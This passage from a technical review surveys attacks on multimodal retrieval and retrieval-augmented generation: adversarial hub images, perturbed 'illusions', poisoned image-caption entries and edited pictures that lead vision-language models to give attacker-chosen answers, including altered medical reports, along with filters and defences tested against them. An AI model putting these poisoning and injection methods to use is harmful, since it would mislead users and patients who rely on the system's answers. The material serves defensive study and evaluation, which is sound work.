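With α set to 0, Proxy Targeted Attack maximises the average cosine between an altered image and a set of texts. This is equivalent to pointing the image's embedding towards the centroid of those texts, as shown in the previous section. Zhang, Suya and colleagues aim at the centroid directly in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*. If the texts are a random sample of all requests instead of requests about boats, the altered image becomes an adversarial hub.

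They started from a random image in the database, calculated the centroid of 100 captions from MSCOCO, and ran 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent with a limit of 16/255. They added the altered image to a database of 5,000 images and searched that database with 25,000 captions. For sound, they altered a recording with a limit of 0.05 and searched 816 AudioCaps recordings. They repeated each experiment with 100 different hubs, and the table gives the average results as percentages of queries.

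| Search and encoder | Correct item first, no hub | Correct item first, one hub | Hub first | Hub in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image, ImageBind | 48.4 | 10.9 | 85.1 | 99.0 |
| Text to image, OpenCLIP ViT | 48.5 | 11.3 | 84.4 | 98.9 |
| Text to image, OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 28.3 | 1.4 | 97.6 | 99.7 |
| Text to image, AudioCLIP | 18.8 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 87.5 |
| Text to sound, ImageBind | 10.6 | 7.3 | 52.2 | 81.3 |
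| Text to sound, AudioCLIP | 6.2 | 2.5 | 58.0 | 85.8 |

With ImageBind, the adversarial hub ranked first for an average of 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

With ImageBind, the correct image was in the top ten for 81.0% of captions before the attack and 79.8% after it, so a generator given ten images would lose little except the one slot the hub takes. But a generator given only the first result would receive the hub instead of the correct image for most requests.

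In one example from the sound experiment, a search for "Soothing jazz tunes" returns an altered recording of a barking dog. The altered recording competes with only 816 others, and even without the attack, the encoders rank the correct recording first for only about one caption in ten or fewer. A better encoder would make the correct recordings harder for the hub to outrank. The experiment didn't include CLAP, the encoder used in the music and audio generators described earlier, so the 52% and 58% figures can't be applied directly to those systems.

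The attack is not very sensitive to the size of the perturbation. In ImageBind, halving the limit to 8/255 lowered the hub's share of first places from 85.1% to 62.8%, while raising the limit to 64/255 increased the share only to 91.5%. Using more than 100 sample captions also added little.

The choice of centre matters more. A hub aimed at the medoid, the real caption closest to the rest of the sample, came first for only 11.8% of captions. Even the most typical caption has details of its own, which averaging removes.

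Hubs were much less effective when the queries were images. In searches of 200 bird photographs, the hub ranked first for 4.1% to 20.0% of queries, depending on the encoder. It reached the top ten for 66.7% to 90.7%, but the top ten makes up 5% of such a small database. These results are relevant to systems that answer questions about a picture by searching for similar pictures.

### Hubs for one subject

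Zhang, Suya and colleagues also made hubs for narrower sets of captions in ImageBind. Some hubs targeted every caption containing a particular word, and others each targeted one of 1,000 clusters of captions.

| Hub | Targeted captions: first | Targeted captions: top ten | Unrelated captions: first | Unrelated captions: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| One cluster | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

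Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so their centroid is a poor match for many of them. Captions in a cluster are close together by construction, which explains the perfect score.

The cluster hubs are easier to notice than the percentages suggest. An average cluster contains 25 captions, but a typical hub would also come first for about 2,150 unrelated captions, or 8.6% of the rest. An operator who checked which requests retrieved the image would therefore see mostly unrelated ones, though the paper calls this "a modest trade-off". The word hubs come first for only about 50 unrelated captions.

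These hubs also had an advantage a real attacker would lack. The researchers built each word hub from all the captions that contained the word, so the test did not include unfamiliar wording. In another experiment, they built hubs from other collections' captions and tested them on MSCOCO captions. The table shows how often the hub ranked first.

| Source of the sample captions | Hub for all requests | Hub for one word | Hub for one cluster |
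|---|---|---|---|
| Bird photographs (CUB-200) | 4.8% | 18.2% | 71.6% |
| Sounds (AudioCaps) | 10.6% | 58.9% | 96.7% |
| Videos (MSR-VTT) | 35.8% | 67.1% | 91.1% |

An attacker who wants to reach all requests needs sample text that resembles them. A hub built from video captions lost more than half of its success, even though those captions describe people and objects much as MSCOCO does. For a single subject, captions from another source can work well enough, because people describe that subject in similar ways across sources.

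The cluster figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers clustered both collections together and so needed the MSCOCO captions to decide which samples belonged with them. The word figures vary a lot between words, with standard deviations of 20 to 31 percentage points. Two of the word figures are higher than the 28.6% for hubs built from MSCOCO itself, possibly because the two experiments used different words, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

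### Encoders that the attacker can't inspect

An illusion calculated on one encoder is more likely to fool another if the two are closely related. ImageBind is built on a CLIP model with a vision transformer (ViT), and AudioCLIP on one with a ResNet-50, an older type of image network. Zhang, Jha and colleagues found that images altered for OpenCLIP's ViT encoder fooled ImageBind every time but AudioCLIP only 1% of the time. Images altered for OpenCLIP's ResNet-50 encoder fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time and never fooled ImageBind.

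Calculating one perturbation for both OpenCLIP encoders together closed the gap, with success rates of 100% against ImageBind and 90% against AudioCLIP. But the AudioCLIP results are for a partly trained version that is still close to CLIP, and the illusions didn't transfer to the finished model.

Hubs transferred less widely. Zhang, Suya and colleagues calculated each hub on three of their four encoders and tested it on the fourth.

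| Target encoder | Hub from the other three encoders: first | Hub from 100,000 calls to the target: first | Hub from 100,000 calls to the target: top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 76.9% | 0.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT | 76.2% | 0.7% | 15.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 0.2% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 23.4% |

ImageBind and OpenCLIP ViT were vulnerable because each had a close relative among the other three models. AudioCLIP and OpenCLIP ResNet-50 are also related, and illusions had transferred between them about 90% of the time, but hubs almost never did. An illusion only has to score higher for one label than for the others, while a hub has to outscore 5,000 images for thousands of captions. A perturbation that loses part of its effect in transfer can therefore still work as an illusion but fail as a hub.

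Both groups also tried attacks that query the target encoder without using its gradients. They adapted the Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that raise the similarity. Against ImageBind, illusions succeeded 98% of the time after an average of 18,942 queries, but hubs rarely ranked first even after 100,000 queries.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues used this method on Titan, Amazon's commercial embedding model, whose workings are secret. When the attack started from an unaltered image, Titan matched the image to the attacker's label in 30% of 50 attempts. Illusions made with other encoders succeeded only 3% of the time on their own, but using them as the starting point for the query attack raised the success rate to 42%. At Amazon's prices, the combined attack cost about $1.08 per image.

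Those illusions might not be retrieved often if planted in a database. Their average cosine similarity with the target label was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for correct images and labels in Titan. A score of 0.42 can be enough for the target label to outrank the other labels for the same image, but many genuine images of the subject in a database would score higher. The attack stopped as soon as it succeeded at classification, so more queries might have raised the score.

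Hubs had modest success against working retrieval software. The database company Pinecone publishes an image search application that uses its own variant of CLIP. In a test on this application, hubs calculated on OpenCLIP ViT ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. The application compares images with images, which is harder for a hub, so the result doesn't show how well the same hubs would do in a commercial text search.

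### Cleaning the input before embedding it

A perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so an operator can try to destroy it by compressing, blurring or slightly rotating every image before embedding it. This works well against attackers who don't expect it. JPEG compression cut the success of illusions from 100% to 5% in ImageBind and to 27% in AudioCLIP.

An attacker who expects compression can include an approximation of it in the gradient calculation. When Zhang, Jha and colleagues did this, their new illusions succeeded 88% and 94% of the time after compression. In ImageBind, the illusions' average cosine similarity to their targets was 0.40, down from 0.77 for the same number of steps without compression, but still above the 0.29 for correct pairs.

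Illusions made to survive JPEG compression also weakened another check, which compares an image's embedding with those of slightly transformed copies. In ImageBind, genuine images had an average cosine similarity of 0.88 with their copies, while ordinary illusions averaged only 0.37. The JPEG-resistant illusions averaged 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of genuine images.

Cleaning also makes ordinary searches worse. Zhang, Suya and colleagues tested six common transformations, including JPEG compression, blur and colour changes, and found that they reduced top-1 recall on clean data by 14.1% on average. Hubs designed to withstand these transformations still ranked first for 24.6% of captions in ImageBind, down from 85.1%. That is about 6,150 captions, some 60 times as many as for the strongest natural hub.

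Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, tried to remove the perturbation with less damage to the image. They passed each image through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some randomness. This tends to remove fine details that don't belong to natural images. They reconstructed each image ten times, ran the rest of the system on all ten versions, and took the majority result.

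They tested this on ready-made illusions for ImageBind, with BindDiffusion generating pictures from the embeddings.

| Treatment | Altered image: attacker's label | Altered image: original label | Unaltered image: original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 42% |
| JPEG compression | 0% | 25% | 37% |
| Small random rotation, shift or scaling | 0% | 32% | 36% |
| Ten reconstructions and a vote | 0% | 43% | 46% |

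All three treatments stopped the attack, so the advantage of reconstruction is that it preserves more of the original content. Reconstruction also slightly improved the results for unaltered images, probably because the vote evens out some of BindDiffusion's errors. The operator of a retrieval system would have to replace the vote, for example with an average of the ten embeddings, because a database entry has no label to vote on.

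Akbarian and colleagues also let the attacker calculate gradients through the autoencoder. After 3,000 steps, most altered images had a cosine below 0.19 with their target, while attacks on the unprotected encoder generally passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one search method failed. The autoencoder disrupts the gradients that this method relies on, so an attacker might succeed with a different one.

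Evidence from other attacks is less favourable to cleaning. Zhifang Zhang and colleagues tested blur, JPEG, geometric changes and a diffusion model that removes perturbations. On XmediaNet with LanguageBind, images altered towards a single text ranked first for only 10% to 12% of queries after any of these treatments. Images altered with several sample texts ranked first for 89% after blur, 72% after the diffusion model, 63% after geometric changes and 52% after JPEG. The attacker had allowed for every treatment except the diffusion model when calculating the perturbation.

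The success of reconstruction against single-target illusions may therefore not extend to images aimed at a whole subject, or to hubs. These tests also cleaned only images. An operator of a music system could similarly compress or resample uploaded recordings, but the experiments don't show whether a perturbation would survive.

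## How do planted captions and images mislead systems that answer from pictures?

Entries in a knowledge base for answering questions about pictures usually pair an image with text, so an attacker can use one to get an entry retrieved and the other to supply a false answer.

The attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker changes the text, the photograph, or both. In some, the attacker writes false text beside a genuine photograph, and in others the attacker also alters the photograph. One attack changes only what the photograph shows, and the system writes the caption itself.

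### One question from search to answer

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, use the question "How many toes does a rooster have?" as an example. Suppose the knowledge base holds a clear photograph of a rooster with the caption "A rooster in a farmyard", among thousands of other pairs. The text encoder embeds the question, and the system compares the result with the stored pictures, the stored captions, or both. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write a score that combines the two as:

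$$\text{score}(q,I,t)=\alpha\,(e_q\cdot e_I)+(1-\alpha)\,(e_q\cdot e_t)$$

Here *e*_q, *e*_I and *e*_t are the embeddings of the question, the picture and its text, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The search ignores the text at α = 1 and the picture at α = 0.

The system passes the question and the highest-scoring pair to a vision-language model. The caption doesn't mention toes, so the model has to rely on the image of the rooster's feet, and it answers "four". The answer to a question about a church's construction date would have to come from the text instead.

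An attacker can plant a false answer in either the caption or the image, for example by writing that roosters have five toes or by using a photograph of a rooster with five.

The caption half of the score is easier to exploit for retrieval than the image half. Suppose α is 0.5 and the question has a cosine of 0.30 with the rooster photograph and 0.60 with its caption, for a score of 0.45. An attacker uploads the same photograph with a caption that repeats the question, which raises the caption's cosine to 0.85 and the score to 0.575. To reach that score with the original caption, the attacker would have to raise the picture's cosine from 0.30 to 0.55.

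These figures are invented, but they follow from the modality gap. A caption that copies the question can reach a cosine of 1, while even a correct picture usually scores around 0.3. An attacker can also push a picture above 0.3 by perturbing it, as adversarial illusions did, but that requires access to an encoder, which copying the question does not.

### False text with a copied or altered picture

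*Poisoned-MRAG* attacks systems in which the user submits a photograph with a question. The simpler version of the attack plants a copy of that photograph. The copy's embedding matches the user's exactly, so the attacker doesn't need to calculate anything. The planted text is the question followed by a misleading description, much like the text that Zou and colleagues planted for systems without pictures.

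This is called a dirty-label attack because the picture and the text don't belong together. A person checking the pair might notice the mismatch. In the clean-label version, the attacker starts with a picture that fits the misleading description and perturbs it until the encoder places it near the user's photograph. The pair then looks consistent, but the attacker needs access to the retriever.

*Poisoned-MRAG* reports success rates of up to 98% after planting five image-text pairs per question in the InfoSeek database, about 0.001% of its 481,782 pairs. InfoSeek's questions are about the subject of a photograph, and the answer often isn't visible in the picture, so the model has to rely on retrieved text. The small percentage matters less than it seems to because the planted pairs compete only with entries close to the question and photograph, both of which the attacker knew in advance.

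An attacker can also redirect the answer to a chosen query with a single planted image-text sample, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did in *PoisonedEye* (ICML 2025). They built the sample to meet one condition for retrieval and another for generation. According to Rujin Liang and colleagues, its text works as an injected instruction to the model. Such an instruction can work whatever the picture shows, but a false description looks more like a caption.

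The local attack in *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) plants one image-caption pair for each question. The attacker invents a wrong answer, writes a caption that supports it, and uses an image generator to produce a matching picture. An attacker with access to the retriever then perturbs the picture to bring its embedding closer to the question's, which gets the pair retrieved. The picture's visible content still supports the wrong answer.

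On MultimodalQA (MMQA), the planted pair ranked first for 88.8% of questions and the true pair for 8.8%. In this version of the attack, the attacker had access to the retriever, and the system had no reranker, a second model that reorders the search results before they reach the generator.

### False text with an untouched picture

Many websites protect their pictures more carefully than the text around them. A shop may let sellers write product descriptions, and a news archive may ask volunteers to caption its photographs. Edemacu and Shokri designed their attack, MM-MEPA, for such sites. The attacker can edit captions, tags and descriptions or add new entries, but does not change any existing picture.

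A false caption has to stay close to the question to be retrieved, and close enough to the picture to avoid looking out of place. Edemacu and Shokri express this as:

$$t^*=\arg\max_{t}\;e_q\cdot e_t\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad e_I\cdot e_t\ge\tau$$

The threshold τ is the lowest similarity to the picture that the attacker will accept. To solve this approximately, the attacker has GPT-4.1 mini write several candidate captions, each containing the false claim. A program embeds them, discards those below the threshold, and keeps the one closest to the question. For the rooster, a caption such as "a rooster showing the five toes of its foot" would probably pass, because most of it describes the picture correctly and encoders respond weakly to a single wrong detail.

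The attack is meant to work without knowledge of the retriever or generator. But choosing captions requires embeddings, so an attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder would have to use a different one and hope that it gives similar scores.

Edemacu and Shokri planted one caption for each of 230 questions from MMQA and 2,511 from WebQA, which draws its pictures and captions from the web. The results below are for two of their four retrievers, with BLIP-2 as the generator.

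| Question set and retriever | Planted caption retrieved | Correct answers, clean → poisoned | Answers counted as the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, CLIP | 40.4% | 44.8% → 31.3% | 50.0% |
| MMQA, SigLIP | 86.5% | 29.1% → 7.4% | 91.6% |
| WebQA, CLIP | 89.1% | 36.0% → 5.8% | 64.5% |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 11.4% | 32.4% → 28.1% | 25.4% |

In the last row, the system gave the attacker's answer more than twice as often as it retrieved the attacker's caption, probably because of how answers were scored. An answer counts as the attacker's if it appears anywhere in the planted caption, whether or not the system retrieved that caption. A planted caption for a picture of a red barn will probably contain the word "red", so a model that answers "red" without retrieving the caption still counts as a success for the attack. The fall in correct answers is a more reliable measure of the damage, though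 it doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the ones the attacker wanted.

The headline success rate of 91.6% needs a further qualification, because the planted caption had little competition. Before the attack, SigLIP found the right picture for only 15.2% of MMQA questions, compared with 96.5% for CLIP. SigLIP outperformed CLIP in some of the *Vis-Poison* tests described below, which suggests that its low figure here is due more to how this system combined its scores than to a weak encoder. Edemacu and Shokri connect SigLIP's vulnerability with its poor retrieval, but its retrieval was just as poor on WebQA, where it was the hardest of the four to attack.

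The result for CLIP on WebQA is more convincing. There, the generator received two pairs per question. The system retrieved the planted caption for 89.1% of questions and genuine evidence for 52.8%, so the generator must have had both for at least 41.9%. Yet it answered only 5.8% of questions correctly, so in many of those cases it answered wrongly despite having the true picture and caption beside the false caption.

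LLaVA, the other generator, was misled somewhat less often. With CLIP, it was scored as giving the attacker's answer to 40.1% of MMQA questions and 52.4% of WebQA questions. But it lost at least as many correct answers as BLIP-2, because it had answered more questions correctly before the attack.

The attacker wrote each caption for the exact wording of a question, but retrieval hardly changed when the researchers reworded the questions. An attacker may therefore need to know only what a user will ask about, not how they will phrase it.

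### A false answer in the picture itself

False captions can't mislead a generator that never receives them. Some systems ignore the text that came with a picture, have a vision-language model write a new caption, and use that caption for the search. The generator then answers from the picture alone. Other systems compare the question directly with the pictures and don't use captions.

*Vis-Poison* attacks both kinds of system by editing the picture. The edit is meant to be seen, unlike a perturbation, but it's small and looks natural. For the rooster, the attacker would add or remove a toe.

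A model asked to caption the edited photograph will probably mention a rooster and a farmyard and ignore the feet. The caption is incomplete but correct, so the search finds the picture as easily as before. A question about toes then directs the generator's attention to the feet, where it finds the false detail. The edit works similarly if the system searches pictures directly, because one toe has little effect on the photograph's embedding.

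Rujin Liang and colleagues checked this on 180 pairs of original and edited pictures. The cosine distance between caption embeddings was below 0.2 for 88.3% of the pairs, and the distance between picture embeddings was below 0.2 for 98.9%.

Three models produce the edit. A planner receives the question, the wrong answer and a genuine picture, and writes instructions for the smallest edit that would make the wrong answer correct. It may change an existing sign or label but may not add floating text. An image editor makes the edit, and a verifier checks whether the result clearly supports the wrong answer. If it doesn't, the planner can try again using the verifier's comments. The attacker doesn't need access to the target system, because none of these models is part of it.

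The researchers started with 6,046 questions from WebQA and produced a usable picture for 4,416 of them, or 73%, in a single attempt. They then selected 1,260, split evenly among nine kinds of edit and between easy and hard questions. They added each edited picture to a collection of up to 30,000 ordinary photographs from MSCOCO or Flickr30k, and the system passed only its top result to the generator.

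When CLIP searched the MSCOCO pictures, the edited picture ranked first for 89% of questions with a collection of 1,000 pictures, 75% with 10,000 and 67% with 30,000. With 30,000 pictures, the rate ranged from 57% to 88% across all retrievers and captioning models. When given the edited picture directly, six generators produced the attacker's answer for 69.8% of questions on average.

End-to-end success at 30,000 pictures ranged from 40.2% to 65.4%. The worst captioning model got the edited picture retrieved for 57.2% of questions, and Qwen3.6-Plus gave the attacker's answer for 69.6% of the pictures it received. Multiplying these rates gives 39.8%, close to the lowest end-to-end figure, so pictures that were harder to retrieve seem to have been about as misleading as the rest.

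The success of an edit depended on what it changed.

| Kind of edit | Attacker's answer, average of six generators |
|---|---|
| Colour | 86.9% |
| One object replaced by another | 83.0% |
| Sign or label | 78.6% |
| Surface | 76.3% |
| Person | 74.0% |
| Shape | 59.2% |
| Scene | 58.7% |
| Number of objects | 58.0% |
| Layout | 53.9% |

The rooster is one of the harder targets by this measure because the edit changes a count. Vision-language models often miscount, so a generator may not detect the missing toe and may give the correct answer by accident.

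Rujin Liang and colleagues also tested whether the generators were misled only because they didn't know the answer. They asked each generator every question without a picture. On the questions a generator answered correctly, the edited picture still led it to give the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average, and at least 59% of the time for every generator.

The generators' tendency to follow pictures would be hard to remove without making retrieval less useful. Genuine pictures raised the share of correct answers from 49.3% to 83.6% because the generators based their answers on them. A generator that relied on its memory instead of an edited picture would also disregard a genuine picture whenever its memory was wrong.

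The results probably overstate how often the edited pictures would be retrieved in practice, even though the attacker had no access to the system. The edited pictures show the landmarks, animals and objects that WebQA asks about, while MSCOCO and Flickr30k mostly show everyday scenes, so a picture of a rare hummingbird has few competitors there. The paper describes adding only the edited picture, so the original was apparently missing too. In a knowledge base built to answer such questions, several genuine pictures of the same bird would probably score about as high as the edited one.

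The success rates also exclude the 27% of questions for which the editor failed to produce a usable picture. Counting those as failures would lower the range to roughly 29% to 48%, although an attacker could try again.

### Entries for questions the attacker hasn't seen

In all the results so far, the attacker prepared each entry for a known question. When the questions are unknown, the attacker needs entries that the system retrieves for a wider range of questions, and often accepts a less specific result.

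The global attack by Ha and colleagues plants a single entry to affect every question. Like the hubs described earlier, its picture has an embedding that lies near questions in general. The planted text is irrelevant to any question and is meant to make the system useless. On WebQA, the attack reduced correct answers to zero, but only when the attacker had full access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator.

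Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested attacks on systems that store screenshots of document pages. One planted page could mislead such a system about a chosen question or disrupt its answers to all questions. The attack on all questions failed when the attacker had no access to the models.

An attack on one subject lies between these extremes. One version of *PoisonedEye* uses a single planted sample to target a whole class of queries. *Spa-VLM* (2025) also targets a class of image-question pairs and assigns a wrong answer to each. In one example, the attacker wants the system to answer "courage and faith" when someone submits a picture of a Nazi flag and asks what the symbol represents.

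*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes M3Att, which targets a whole database without the attacker knowing any of its users' questions. The attack is aimed at systems that compare a patient's scan or tissue slide with stored images and pass the closest match and its report to a vision-language model.

Chest X-rays look much alike, so any query to a medical image database already has many close neighbours, and one planted image is unlikely to rank above them all. But the images also form distinct clusters, and M3Att plants one entry for each. The attacker groups a sample of images into 40 clusters, averages the embeddings of the 50 images nearest each centre, and perturbs one new image per cluster so that its embedding moves towards that average. The 40 planted entries make up less than 1% of the database.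 The sample must resemble the images in the database, and Peiru Yang and colleagues suggest collecting it by querying the system.

The planted text must also be plausible, because a model with medical training may reject an obvious error. GPT-5 therefore rewrites genuine reports on points where doctors could reasonably disagree. It changes the severity of a finding, replaces a diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or changes the recommendation, for example from an immediate scan to a follow-up in six months.

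Across five models and five datasets, M3Att reduced performance by 8.78% on average. This average combines many unaffected queries with a few badly affected ones. When GPT-5 classified slides of colorectal tissue, its score fell from 92.0% to 77.4% with CLIP as the retriever and to 68.6% with BGE-VL, on a scale where 0% means guessing. On slides for which the system retrieved a planted entry, the score was 0%. If the other slides were unaffected, the system retrieved planted entries for at most about a quarter of them all. Even under attack, GPT-5 scored higher than the 45.4% it achieved without retrieval. An operator who looked only at the average might therefore conclude that the database was still helping and miss that some patients received answers no better than chance.

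### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The four attacks with published success rates for known questions are all designed to produce a specific wrong answer, but they were tested under very different conditions.

| Attack | Questions and database | Retriever | Generator | Entries planted per question | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Poisoned-MRAG* | InfoSeek, 481,782 pairs | CLIP-based | Eight models | 5 | Up to 98% |
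| Ha and colleagues, local attack with retriever access | MMQA and WebQA | CLIP | LLaVA or Qwen-VL | 1 | 56.8% (MMQA), 23.0% (WebQA) |
| Edemacu and Shokri | MMQA and WebQA | CLIP, OpenCLIP, FLAVA or SigLIP | BLIP-2 or LLaVA | 1 | 36.6–91.6% (MMQA), 24.2–66.7% (WebQA) |
| Rujin Liang and colleagues | WebQA questions, 30,000 pictures from MSCOCO or Flickr30k | Text encoder on captions, or CLIP, SigLIP or Qwen3-VL-Embedding | Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 40.2–65.4% |

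The number of planted entries has a large effect. Five can fill several places in the results and support one another, while a single entry may have to compete with genuine evidence. A single entry can do better when the system retrieves only one result, because the generator then has nothing to compare it with. When Rujin Liang and colleagues gave the generators the top three pictures instead of one, the share of answers matching the attacker's fell from 70.6% to 63.1%.

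The databases differ in their relevance to the questions as well as in size. InfoSeek's 481,782 pairs include material on the subjects of its questions, while the 30,000 photographs in the *Vis-Poison* tests mostly show unrelated subjects. A smaller collection of relevant pictures could be harder to attack than a larger collection of irrelevant ones.

The closest comparison is on MMQA and WebQA, where Edemacu and Shokri used the same questions as Ha and colleagues. With CLIP on MMQA, Ha and colleagues got their planted pair retrieved for 88.8% of questions by altering the picture, while Edemacu and Shokri got theirs retrieved for 40.4% using the caption alone. Altering the picture apparently made retrieval about twice as likely. On WebQA the difference was much smaller, 99.8% against 89.1%.

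The final answers are harder to compare, even on the same questions, because the studies score them differently. Edemacu and Shokri count an attack as successful if the answer appears in the planted caption, which is generous to the attacker. Rujin Liang and colleagues use a language model, Gemma 4-31B, to check whether the answer means the same as the attacker's. They also used the same model to generate the wrong answers, plan the edits and approve the finished pictures, so an error in interpreting a question could affect every stage.

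The generators also differ in age, with BLIP-2 dating from 2023 and GPT-5.4 from 2026. If captions mislead the older model more easily, its age may explain part of MM-MEPA's success. A fair ranking would require running all four attacks on the same database with the same generator, and subtracting the wrong answers that the system already gives without an attack.

### What carries over to music and image generation

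None of these attacks has been tested on a system that generates music. Ha and colleagues list audio among the media they did not test, and Rujin Liang and colleagues list both audio and video. Some parts of the attacks should still work on music systems, because the search works in much the same way there.

Music and sound databases also pair recordings with captions. If the search combines the two, an attacker can probably mislead it more easily by repeating the request in the caption than by altering the sound, for the same reason as in the rooster example.

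False captions attached to genuine recordings could matter most in a system like Re-AudioLDM, whose generator receives both and improves more from the captions. Such a generator might follow a false caption even when the recording contradicts it, just as BLIP-2 often followed false captions that contradicted pictures.

Steering a music generator is probably easier than causing a wrong answer to a factual question. A model may already know the answer to a question about a rooster's toes, so the attacker must overcome that knowledge. A request for music has no correct answer, and nothing a music generator has learned contradicts a caption that pairs sleep with a low drone. But the planted caption can still conflict with the user's own words, for instance when someone asks for solo piano and the caption describes a choir.

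M3Att comes closest to the music attack in how it chooses a target. Its attacker replaces a disease with another that looks similar on a scan, while Wen and colleagues replace sleep music with horror music that sounds similar. Both attacks exploit cases where the same evidence fits two descriptions with very different consequences. A specialist can later establish which diagnosis was right, but only listeners can judge whether the music is suitable for sleep, and they may disagree.

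*Vis-Poison* relies on a detail that the captioning model ignores but a later question makes the generator focus on. This method carries over less well to music, because a request for calm piano doesn't point to any particular second of a retrieved recording. If someone hid a brief scream in a quiet piece, an automatic caption might omit it, but the generator might lose it too, because it draws on the general character of the recording. A system that receives only captions would never process the scream itself.

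Edited pictures are a more plausible threat to image generation, where retrieval often supplies the appearance of something the generator doesn't know well. Rujin Liang and colleagues note that an image generator asked for a blue-chinned sapphire, a hummingbird, may produce a generic blue bird. A retrieved photograph could correct this, but an edited one could give the bird the wrong colour or beak. Since the output can be factually wrong, researchers could measure the attack's success much as they do for questions, by checking whether the false detail appears in the generated picture.

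For most other requests, the effect varies in degree, and researchers would need people to compare clean and poisoned outputs, as in the listening test suggested earlier for music. The percentages in the table above can't replace such a test because they depend on questions with a single short answer.

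## What can filtering stop?

A filter removes an entry or lowers its rank because of its source or content. It can act when someone uploads the entry, when a request arrives, or between search and generation. Every filter also removes some genuine entries, so the operator has to choose a threshold that keeps this loss acceptable.

The papers that introduced four of the attacks on systems that answer from pictures also report tests of filters against them, and most planted entries got through. Wen and colleagues tested no filters on their text-to-music system, so the conclusions about music below are inferred from the picture tests and from how each filter works.

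### Where an entry comes from

An operator can accept entries only from known publishers, limit uploads per account, or hold new entries for review. Review takes staff time, and strict rules reduce coverage. Accepting only known publishers, for example, would exclude many amateur recordings, which may be the only examples of the rare sounds that retrieval is meant to supply.

RAGRank, a 2025 defence for text retrieval that Tran and colleagues review, adds the authority of an entry's source to the entry's retrieval score. This gives little protection on a respected site that anyone can edit. Checking only new uploads would miss some versions of Edemacu and Shokri's attack, in which the attacker can rewrite the captions of existing entries. Upload limits would hinder attacks that need thousands of entries, but not those that need only one entry per question.

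Records of who supplied each entry are also useful after an attack. Tran and colleagues describe methods for tracing a text system's bad answer to the retrieved documents most responsible for it. The operator could then remove everything else from the same source. But someone first has to notice the bad output, which is less likely when it is music that merely doesn't suit its purpose.

### Removing duplicates

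The simplest version of *Poisoned-MRAG* plants five copies of the user's photograph, each with misleading text. To remove such copies, the researchers computed every image's SHA-256 hash, a short code that is the same for identical files and different after any change. Computing these hashes takes little processing power.

*Poisoned-MRAG* reports that this filter lowered the attack's success from 98% to 54% on the InfoSeek questions. On OVEN, another set of questions about pictures, success fell only from 96% to 78%. The share of results that were planted pairs fell from 100% to 33%, or one place in three, so the system apparently still retrieved the remaining copy every time. The filter had no effect on the clean-label version of the attack, in which every picture is different.

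An attacker could probably avoid an exact-match filter by changing one pixel in each copy. A looser comparison would catch near-copies, but it would also remove genuine photographs of the same building from the same angle. Even exact matching can remove useful entries when a database stores one picture with several different captions.

One option for captions is SeCon-RAG, a 2025 defence for text retrieval that filters the database by meaning and by clusters of similar texts. Five captions that an attacker wrote to target one request about sleep might form such a cluster, but so might five genuine captions of lullabies.

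### Unnatural text, instructions and false claims

A common test for unnatural text is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each word from the words before it. For a text of *n* words or word fragments, it is:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity filter runs a small language model once on each entry and removes texts whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the words lower probabilities. For example, if it gives every word a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The filter would probably also remove many genuine music captions that consist of tags, foreign words or the names of rare instruments.

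Ha and colleagues tested a perplexity filter that detected none of their attacks when the limit was the highest perplexity of any answer from the clean system. With the limit at the average, the filter flagged 31% to 33% of clean answers and 24% to 33% of answers from poisoned systems, so it couldn't tell them apart. Both tests measured the perplexity of the system's answers, not of the planted captions, so they don't show whether the filter could detect an odd caption.

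According to Tran and colleagues, GMTP, a 2025 method for text retrieval, uses the retriever's gradients to find the words in a passage that contribute most to its similarity score. It then hides those words and checks whether a language model would have predicted them. A passage that depends on improbable words is suspicious even if the rest of it is fluent.

Other filters look for instructions to the model or for false statements. Rujin Liang and colleagues used both OpenAI's detector for attempts to override a model's instructions and a language model that could search the web to check facts. They tested this combination against several attacks, using the same 180 samples. It blocked all the *PoisonedEye* texts, which contain injected instructions, and often blocked the false passages of *PoisonedRAG* and *MM-PoisonRAG*.

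The filter was much less effective against *Vis-Poison*, which plants edited pictures without any text. GPT-5.4 captioned the pictures, and the filter blocked only 22.8% of the captions, because most didn't mention the edited detail. These rates cover planted material only, so they don't show how many genuine captions the filter would block. Searching the web for every entry in a large database would also be expensive.

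### Agreement between a caption and its picture or sound

An agreement check embeds both halves of a pair and rejects the pair if their cosine similarity is too low. The operator can reuse embeddings the system has already computed, so the check adds almost no computation. Builders of large image-text collections often use it to remove mismatched captions.

Ha and colleagues set the limit so that 5% of more than 50,000 genuine pairs would fail. The check detected none of their planted pairs, which means every planted picture matched its caption better than the worst 5% of genuine pictures matched theirs. This is less surprising for the local attack, because an image generator had made each picture from its caption.

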